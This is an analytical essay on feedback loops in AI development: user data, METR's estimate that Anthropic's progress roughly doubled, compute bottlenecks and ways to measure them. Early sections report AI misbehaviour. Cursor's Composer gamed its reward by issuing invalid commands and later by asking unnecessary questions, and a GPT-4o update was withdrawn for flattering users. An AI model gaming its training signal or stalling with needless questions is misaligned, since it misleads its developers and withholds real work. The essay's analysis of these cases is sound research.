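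Conversations can be useful for training even when users don't rate the replies. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original reply with the one it would have written had it seen the user's next message. If the user complains about the tone, for example, the model learns to prefer the reply it would have written knowing about the complaint. Training on real conversations this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. This is better evidence of a general gain than clicks or emojis, but it doesn't show how much such training would add to a frontier model.

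*Interactive Training* (2025) describes a smaller case. Over two weeks, developers collected 746 demonstrations from users of a simulated operating system and used them to keep training the deployed model. The paper gives examples of the improvement but doesn't measure it.

Companies differ in how directly they use such data. According to Jain, most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months. This is a competitor's description from September 2025, so it is weak evidence of what other companies do now. Meta took its training examples from real conversations with its chatbot, according to its paper. Neither account gives the share of a model's total improvement that comes from users.

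### When feedback makes a model worse

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. User ratings had helped cause the problem. Feedback from users can therefore slow progress, since a laboratory that withdraws an update loses time and any real improvements the update contained.

Meta's experiment measured a similar trade-off. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the model maintained them. The version that gained 28 per cent more hearts lost the most helpfulness. Too much weight on hearts also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal.

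Cursor's model, Composer, learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor corrected both problems after its staff noticed them.

Users can also be wrong about whether a model has succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 deployments of two weeks to a year. Each day, a small model worked on 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their requests. When a separate model judged success from their reactions, 80 per cent of the accepted attempts were failures for which customers had thanked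 the model. Across 97 two-week deployments on a shopping test, models with more failures in their training data performed worse by the end (rank correlation −0.81).

Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. They had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models might judge better. But even a larger model can't learn something from a customer's reaction that the customer doesn't know.

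Kongsilp also cites research in which models trained on their own output degraded over several generations. One way this can happen is through the loss of rare material. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular fact, and each new model learns only from a thousand documents written by the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those documents mentions the fact, and later models then cannot recover it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping human text in the training set and checking model-written text before training on it.

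Adding training data can make even a good model worse. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a case in which an automated system for improving small models trained one to 99.3 per cent accuracy with a single well-designed training set. When the system added examples to fix the remaining errors, the model got worse, so the system returned to the earlier version.

### How strong the data loop looks

Cunningham and colleagues, citing Farboodi and colleagues (2025), describe an economy-wide version of this loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, the additional activity generates more data, and the data makes AI more capable. They also cite Farboodi and colleagues for the risk that a shortage of high-quality data could hold capability back.

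The elasticity of capability with respect to data isn't known from public evidence, but generous assumptions give a rough sense of the data loop's strength. Suppose that one per cent more useful training data improves a model as much as one per cent more training compute, and that data from users grows as fast as revenue. The data loop's strength is then the high estimate for the revenue loop, 0.6, multiplied by the share of useful data that comes from users. A share of 5 per cent would give a strength of 0.03, and a share of 50 per cent would give 0.3. Both shares are invented for illustration.

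By this calculation, the data loop is probably weaker than the research and revenue loops, but it can act much faster. Cursor's cycle takes hours, while new chips can take more than a year to arrive. Even a weak loop adds something when the others are strong. For example, increasing the combined strength from 0.6 to 0.63 raises the long-run multiplier from 2.5 to 2.7.

The calculation could underestimate the loop if users provide information that developers can't get elsewhere. A few thousand records of how agents fail at real jobs might improve a model more than billions of additional web pages, especially if developers use them to design graded environments. The relevant measure is therefore user data's share of the value of all training data rather than its share of tokens, and no laboratory has published it. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of how much laboratories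 spend on data. A laboratory could learn much more by training two otherwise identical models, one with its customers' data and one without, and comparing them on a broad set of tests.

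## Explaining the accelerations since 2024

AI capability across the industry began to grow faster in 2024, and Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. Epoch AI links the industry's speed-up to reasoning models, while METR thinks most of Anthropic's current speed-up comes from AI. Other explanations are plausible for both speed-ups.

### Reasoning models and the 2024 speed-up

To test for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI judged each curve mainly by how well a version fitted to early data predicted scores over the next six months, which penalises curves that bend only to fit past scores.

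Progress accelerated on the mathematics index, the ECI and METR's time horizon. Across the three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models is steeper and starts with a one-off jump. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases had not made progress look faster than it was.

The pair of lines had an advantage because it used information about which models were reasoning models, while the other curves used only dates. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. A strengthening feedback loop would produce a smooth curve, so although two straight lines suggest a change in method, their fit alone doesn't rule out feedback. The timing of the acceleration is better evidence against feedback, since coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have helped researchers much.

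The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models for such conditions. If so, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of task that developers trained for. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

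Reinforcement learning could explain the initial jump, but only something that kept growing could explain the steeper line afterwards. One candidate is the compute used for reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly at first because it started from so little. In that case the boost would be temporary. Suppose a laboratory initially uses 1 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then increases the former 100-fold a year and the latter fivefold. Total training compute grows 5.9-fold in the first year, only slightly faster than before, so an analyst who looks at the total will probably attribute the improvement to algorithms. After about 18 months, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. If both then grow fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning doubles 2.3 times a year instead of 6.6, and its contribution to progress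 falls by about two thirds.

This slowdown has not clearly appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, observes that the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly since the speed-up, at about twice the earlier rate. The 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no sign of one until late 2025. The industry trend can therefore stay straight while different companies speed up at different times.

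### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier leading models. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so the jump equaled roughly five months of progress at that rate. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research.

Outsiders suggested that Mythos Preview's jump came from a larger training run. If an AECI point is worth about the same as an ECI point, a run 2.4 times as large as the trend predicted would be enough to explain it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend. This favours a larger run as the explanation, since better methods should have helped Opus 4.7 too. But Anthropic may have chosen the methods for Opus 4.7 before those for Mythos Preview, or the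 new methods may work well only in larger runs.

The two explanations are also compatible, because researchers have to work out how to make a larger run succeed. AI assistance plays little part in either, so the jump by itself is poor evidence that the research loop had become strong.

### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses much more evidence than a single model. It estimates a roughly twofold speed-up relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on growth in compute. Most of the project's staff came to accept the estimate, but some disagreement remained.

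Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, compute for different kinds of training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

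The main published measurement, a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, comes from AECI scores and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate also depends on the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which is well below the confidence interval.

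Unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, also affect the result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and according to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

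Anthropic's published figures had given a more cautious impression. Its August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so the report's statement was accurate by a narrow margin. But METR said the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

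### How METR arrived at 80 per cent

According to 80,000 Hours, the public part of the argument for METR's rough guess of 80 per cent works largely by elimination. METR had ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

AI assistance fits the timing better. The speed-up began about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, and Anthropic's use of it has grown since. Its staff told METR that Claude had greatly sped up their work. One said people found promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also heard of early signs that Claude was making research contributions of its own, though most of the benefit still came from assisting people.

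An argument by elimination credits AI with whatever other causes don't explain, so METR would overstate AI's share if it missed or underestimated another cause. METR was better placed than outsiders to avoid this mistake because it could examine many of the other inputs directly. But readers can't check how it weighed them, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions covered METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and thezvi says they covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

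Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might not settle what drives the speed-up, because METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

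McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors five days later that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore adds little evidence about the 80 per cent.

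### From the acceleration to current growth

The 80 per cent applies only to the acceleration. If the old growth rate is 1, the current rate is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. AI's part of that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 38 per cent of current growth.

| Part of current growth | Amount, with the old rate as 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the old rate, from all causes | 1.00 | 53% |
| Acceleration attributed to AI | 0.72 | 38% |
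| Acceleration from other causes | 0.18 | 9% |
| Total | 1.90 | 100% |

AI's share would be 27 per cent if the acceleration were 1.5-fold and 51 per cent if it were 2.8-fold, the two ends of the confidence interval. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its share would be 24 per cent. These figures measure AI's additional contribution since October 2025. Any help it gave researchers before then is part of the old rate.

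Training compute kept growing but did not cause the acceleration, and the same arithmetic gives its share of current growth. If it supplied 40 to 60 per cent of growth at the old rate, in line with several of the earlier estimates, and still contributes the same amount, it now accounts for 21 to 32 per cent. Holding training compute constant would probably slow Anthropic's capability growth by more than that, because some new methods help only in larger runs.

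AI's 38 per cent also depends on the chips that run Claude for researchers, and METR's finding covers only training compute. As with the staff surveys, the share of the 0.72 that counts as feedback depends on whether the analysis takes this inference compute as given.

### One jump or a steeper line

80,000 Hours considers an objection by Ord the strongest criticism of METR's estimate. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump, and that without this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

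Removing the 5.8-point jump at Mythos Preview lowers Anthropic's estimated acceleration from 1.9 to roughly 1.5 times the old rate. Anthropic would have gained 13.6 AECI points in a year at the old rate and about 26 at 1.9 times that rate. Subtracting the jump from 26 leaves about 20, which is 1.5 times 13.6. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

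These calculations may correct too much. The size of training runs often rises in steps, and the old trend presumably includes gains from earlier steps. Removing the gain from a step in the later period but not in the earlier one makes the acceleration look too small. A fair comparison would adjust both periods for training compute, which requires figures that Anthropic has not published. Ord and METR could also both be right about compute, because training compute can rise in steps. Mythos could have used far more than the previous model while Anthropic's training compute grew no faster over the whole period.

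Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. This is a reason to give METR's figure more weight than the graph supports, but people who have not seen the redacted evidence cannot say how much more.

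Some of the unreleased models affect the trend more than others. dprkay notes that two of them share dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is only about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Model 4 probably matters more because it is at the end of a short series, where a single point strongly affects the slope. dprkay suspects that it is another Mythos-sized model, in which case part of its high score may come from its size.

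### Whether Anthropic was catching up

METR compares Anthropic's models mainly with the company's earlier ones, so an unusually slow start would exaggerate the acceleration. METR lists this among the main reasons its estimate may be too high. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

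nostalgebraist offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, with the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Ordinary ECI scores show both changes, without any unreleased models. If the two companies adopted the same kind of training at different times, Anthropic's speed-up could be a late version of OpenAI's, and AI assistance might explain little of it.

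This account weakens METR's argument from persistence. METR doubted that a breakthrough could explain a speed-up that had lasted a year, but OpenAI's earlier speed-up also lasted, at a time when coding agents could contribute little. The account also avoids a complication in METR's. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and attributes most of the acceleration to AI only now. For growth to continue at a roughly steady pace, AI's contribution would have had to rise about as fast as the other causes faded, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence.

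It also means the 80 per cent shouldn't be applied to the whole year. Suppose AI's share of the acceleration was 20 per cent in the first quarter, 40 in the second, 60 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The average would be 50 per cent, and AI would account for about 24 per cent of the year's growth instead of 38.

Other evidence supports METR's view. METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, including compute and past improvements, so it was well placed to notice a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up. The organization also reports signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which a late change of method would not explain if it was already complete. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but found it convincing.

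Late adoption probably explains part of the speed-up, especially in 2025. If growth is still accelerating in late 2026, as METR's evidence suggests, late adoption is a weaker explanation for that. Gains from catching up should shrink once Anthropic's reinforcement learning has caught up, whereas gains from AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve. Even so, a slowdown would not be conclusive evidence for late adoption, because a shortage of compute or of good ideas could cause one in either case.

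### Tasks that are easy to grade

Both Epoch AI's study and METR's main measurement rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can train directly on such tasks, so scores may be accelerating faster than general usefulness. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and METR cites AECI's focus on verifiable tasks as another reason it might be overestimating progress.

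METR also says the AECI might underestimate the acceleration, because it sometimes fails to reflect real-world effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to help with famous unsolved problems.

The rate of discoveries is one measure of progress that doesn't rely on tests. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. The records of algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, because better algorithms can directly help developers build the next model.

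Such records are also imperfect measures of progress. The number of reported security flaws can rise because more people are looking for them, and ten minor results can count for more than one major one. Laboratories keep many of their best algorithms secret, so public records could show no change while research inside the laboratories sped up. Even a clear rise would show that AI was producing more discoveries, but would not establish METR's claim that AI made Anthropic's models improve faster.

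### What the estimate implies about researchers

A speed-up in labour produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress, so if METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting much more help from AI than the overall acceleration suggests. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that range, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10-fold because months of faster progress have used up the easy discoveries.

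Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in October. The match is weak support for METR's estimate. METR itself puts little trust in the polls. The average answer had also doubled within a few months, from about 6-fold among staff using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR says only that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

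Greenblatt's formula, described earlier, gives a lower figure than Cotra's. METR estimates that current growth is 1.9 and would be 1.18 without AI's added contribution, so AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Under the formula, this requires all research labour to be about 3.3 times as fast. If the acceleration were only 1.4, AI would make progress 1.3 times as fast, and labour would need to be only twice as fast. Kwa's earlier estimate for individual researchers at Anthropic, based on their output of code, was between these figures, at 2.5 times. The formula does not account for ideas getting harder to find, so 3.3 and 2 are probably too low for a laboratory that has already been moving faster for months.

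Either version is hard to reconcile with Naam's view of the research loop, which implies that feedback would eventually make algorithms improve only about 1.18 times as fast. A 1.4-fold acceleration caused mostly by AI already requires a larger effect than that. Naam could still be right if AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies. Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong, according to 80,000 Hours.

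## Bottlenecks, thresholds and delays

The share of growth attributed to each input depends on the proportions in which laboratories combined their inputs at the time. If AI multiplies research labour while the stock of chips stays the same, those proportions change, and estimates that were accurate can be badly wrong within a year or two.

### When labour outgrows experiments

How wrong it will be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. When σ is zero, the laboratory needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

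A standard formula for research output F, with equal weights on experiments E and labour L, is

F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose E, L and F all start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by ten while the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | Output after 10× labour | Output with unlimited labour | Extra output from a further 1% of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
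| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.09% |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 0.39% |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 0.50% |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit | 0.80% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | no limit | 0.91% |

In every row but the first, 1 per cent more labour initially raised output by 0.5 per cent, so growth accounting would have given labour a weight of 0.5 in each of them. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour reduces that weight to 0.09. A second tenfold increase would raise output by only 9 per cent, whereas output would more than triple if the weight were still 0.5.

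Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for research labour stays the same however much labour grows, so his formula implicitly sets σ at one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. After a tenfold increase in labour, the two assumptions still give similar results, 2.8 and 3.2. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a much larger increase.

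### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory should buy more compute per researcher, and σ is the size of that response. Their first regression, of research compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices, gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

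The second regression replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

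The results differ because models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That growing share looks like substitution of compute for labor when the analysis uses the price of a unit of compute, but like complementarity when it uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment.

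Better data might settle which description is right, but Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second regression holds training compute fixed, which also fixes research compute, so the estimate depends only on changes in headcount and prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong".

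The first estimate is also fragile. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one, though the paper describes the result as qualitatively similar. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from sources such as job postings. A laboratory's success may raise both its wages and its use of compute. Using local wages to correct for this changed little, but the correction can't be very reliable with only four companies.

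The disagreement matters because of their theoretical result that AI labour can't sustain an acceleration by itself if σ is below one and compute is fixed. Software progress would then accelerate only if each discovery made the next easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. Fixed compute would be a substantial obstacle even if σ were exactly one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute has about two thirds of the weight in research. If it stopped growing, the effective return to research would fall to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates of it below one.

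One argument against strong complementarity is that compute per researcher has already risen by orders of magnitude without labour becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against a very low σ for raw compute, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because their number may not have grown.

### Growth spurts

Algorithms can create a bottleneck too, as in the earlier example of a training run that splits its compute equally between two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. Because the compute costs of the two processes add up, Cunningham and colleagues relate overall efficiency A to the efficiencies of the processes, A₁ and A₂, by

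1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI helps to improve only the second process, repeated doublings of A₂ have a shrinking effect.

| Doublings of A₂ | Compute per run | Overall gain from the latest doubling | Second process's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 50% |
| 1 | 75 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6% | 6% |

The last column is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second process, so the loop through AI weakens in proportion. A loop strength of 1.2 at the start would fall to 0.8 after one doubling and to about 0.5 after two, even if AI remained just as good at improving that process. The result is a growth spurt that ends when the process AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. An estimate made during the spurt would greatly overstate AI's later contribution.

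A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already run at 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency.

### Automating the last human step

A constraint can also disappear suddenly. Suppose a research project has ten consecutive steps that each take a person ten hours, and AI takes six minutes to do any step it has learned.

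| Steps automated | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 hours | 1× |
| 1 | 90.1 hours | 1.1× |
| 5 | 50.5 hours | 2.0× |
| 9 | 10.9 hours | 9.2× |
| 10 | 1 hour | 100× |

Automating the first of the ten steps makes the project 11 per cent faster, while automating the last makes it nearly 11 times as fast. The last step accounts for 52 per cent of the logarithmic gain only because it came last. The Shapley value would give each step 10 per cent. A forecaster could not have used either share, calculated after nine steps, to predict the jump from automating the tenth.

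The jump is this large only because AI labour is abundant in the example. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a fixed stock of chips has to cover every automated task, and people can move to the tasks where they are most useful. Suppose AI supplies nine times as much labour as the human staff, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the paper's baseline. Raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 90 per cent then raises research output from 4.2 to 10 times what the staff could produce alone. Automating the remaining 10 per cent adds nothing, because the chips are already spread so thinly that people are as useful on the automated tasks as on the rest.

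In this model too, growth can keep accelerating in a self-sustaining way without ever reaching full automation, provided that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks quickly enough and AI also becomes cheaper to run. This is because, with unlimited AI labour, each halving of that share would raise research output nearly sixfold.

### Matching causes to the right year

A laboratory has to order chips, develop methods and train a model before anyone can measure an improvement, so comparing inputs with results from the same calendar year can credit the wrong cause. Suppose that at the invented laboratory, doubling either AI assistance or spending on data adds three points to the yearly gain, but only from the following year.

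| Year | What changed | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 12 |
| 2 | AI assistance doubled | 12 |
| 3 | Spending on data doubled | 15 |
| 4 | Nothing | 18 |

An analyst who compares figures for the same year will conclude that AI assistance had no effect and that data added three points in year 3. The analyst will treat the further rise in year 4 as a residual and probably count it as algorithmic progress. With the correct delay, AI assistance explains the rise in year 3 and data explains the rise in year 4.

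If every input had grown at a steady rate, the delay would have mattered little, because last year's growth rate would be the same as this year's. Delays matter most when growth rates change, which is when people want to explain acceleration. For example, the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026 can't explain the scores of models that had finished training by then.

Inputs take different amounts of time to affect capability, so shifting them all by one year doesn't solve the problem. A better data filter may help within months, while a data centre can take years to build. With only a few years of data and several inputs growing together, an analyst can often find a set of delays that supports whichever cause they already favoured. Adding researchers can't remove the delays completely, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. Ho and Whitfill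 point out that standard research equations leave out this limit, and so imply that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately.

### Simulation and ablation

These problems all make it harder to say how fast AI would have improved without one of the causes. Researchers can answer that question with a structural simulation, in which they write equations for how the inputs affect one another, then run them with and without a particular feedback loop.

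*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* excludes the revenue loop by holding compute and human staff fixed. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if the returns to research exceed one for both efficiency and capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. The baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. Of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of evidence, 49 per cent produced a self-sustaining acceleration.

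The paper warns that 49 per cent isn't a probability. The simulation is more useful for showing which input is most worth measuring. Knowing the true pace of efficiency gains would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent depends on how the pace of efficiency gains combines with the other inputs.

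The simulation includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It also measures past growth in research effort by staff numbers alone. Ho and Whitfill's figures, which include compute for experiments, imply that effort grew about a third faster. Using their figure would lower the return for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.8.

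Ablation experiments, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, rely less on assumptions because they use real models. They can show what a method or dataset contributes, but only at the scale tested. Ho and Whitfill note that testing at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

Ablations also can't show how researchers found a method. A laboratory could train a model without the changes AI proposed and compare it with the released version. This would measure the value of those changes, but would overstate AI's contribution if people would soon have found some of them anyway.

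### Random assignment

A trial that randomly gave AI tools to some researchers but not others would include that effect, because the researchers without AI could still find the same ideas. METR's trials with software developers came closest to this, but they measured AI's effect on the time a task takes, not its effect on a laboratory's next model.

Even that narrower measurement has become difficult. Besides the developers who refused to work without AI, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes many who now run agents on several tasks at once. If three tasks each take an hour but run at the same time, the developer finishes three times as much work as the time per task suggests. Randomizing whole teams and measuring their total output over months would avoid this problem, but teams in one laboratory share code and ideas, so the teams without AI would still benefit from it.

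Randomly assigning compute would test the bottleneck directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary research labour, but consider this expensive. They suggest using AI instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

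Such a trial would be more informative if the change in labour were large. In the earlier formula, doubling labour alone raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58. Research results vary so much that a small trial could miss this difference, and managers are unlikely to guess it accurately. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.6 times in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect. AI labour might make such a large increase affordable.

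In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the experiment among the data they wanted. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments were feasible, and preferred to track progress on specific obstacles to automating research, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. That would help forecast when the last human step will be automated, but wouldn't show how far compute limits research now.

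Comparing researchers who already have different amounts of compute is a poor substitute. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found that compute was correlated with citations and national funding. But a successful group may attract more money for chips, so the correlation doesn't show that chips made its research better. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, is more sceptical, as its title indicates. Citations are also a weak measure of how much an idea improves a model.

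### Chip controls and training pauses

Outside events sometimes change one input for some laboratories but not others. The most obvious example is American export controls on advanced chips, which restricted Chinese laboratories' access to compute without directly changing their staff or methods. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a study presented in April 2026, looked at successive phases of restrictions on Nvidia chips and found that benchmark performance improved after them.

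By itself, this doesn't show that the controls were harmless or stimulated innovation, since benchmark scores were rising in most places anyway. Judging their effect requires knowing whether Chinese laboratories improved more slowly than they would have without the controls. Comparing Chinese and American laboratories before and after each phase would help, but only if the two groups would otherwise have improved in parallel.

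How much the controls restrict access to chips is also uncertain. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* points to a large black market and to companies that use chips located abroad, and argues that scarcity led Chinese companies to develop more efficient methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that leading American companies also keep improving efficiency, and that the controls impose cumulative constraints rather than an absolute barrier. That the constraints are cumulative is a good reason not to expect a sudden effect, since laboratories keep the chips they already have and fall behind only gradually as competitors buy more.

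Chinese laboratories can also use methods published elsewhere, and distil foreign models, without much compute. So even if export controls had only a small effect on their models, that would not prove that compute matters little for discovering new methods. In Barnett's analysis, a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, and export controls can hardly keep a laboratory below that number of chips.

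The training pauses of 2026, when companies stopped some of their training over safety concerns, are unlikely to show clearly how much progress depended on the paused runs, even if research continued. Any later dip in capability growth would probably be too small to identify. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a complete two-week halt would reduce growth on the AECI by only about one point, less than the gap between some models released at about the same time. The dip would also appear only after a delay, and researchers could use the freed chips for experiments that make later models better.

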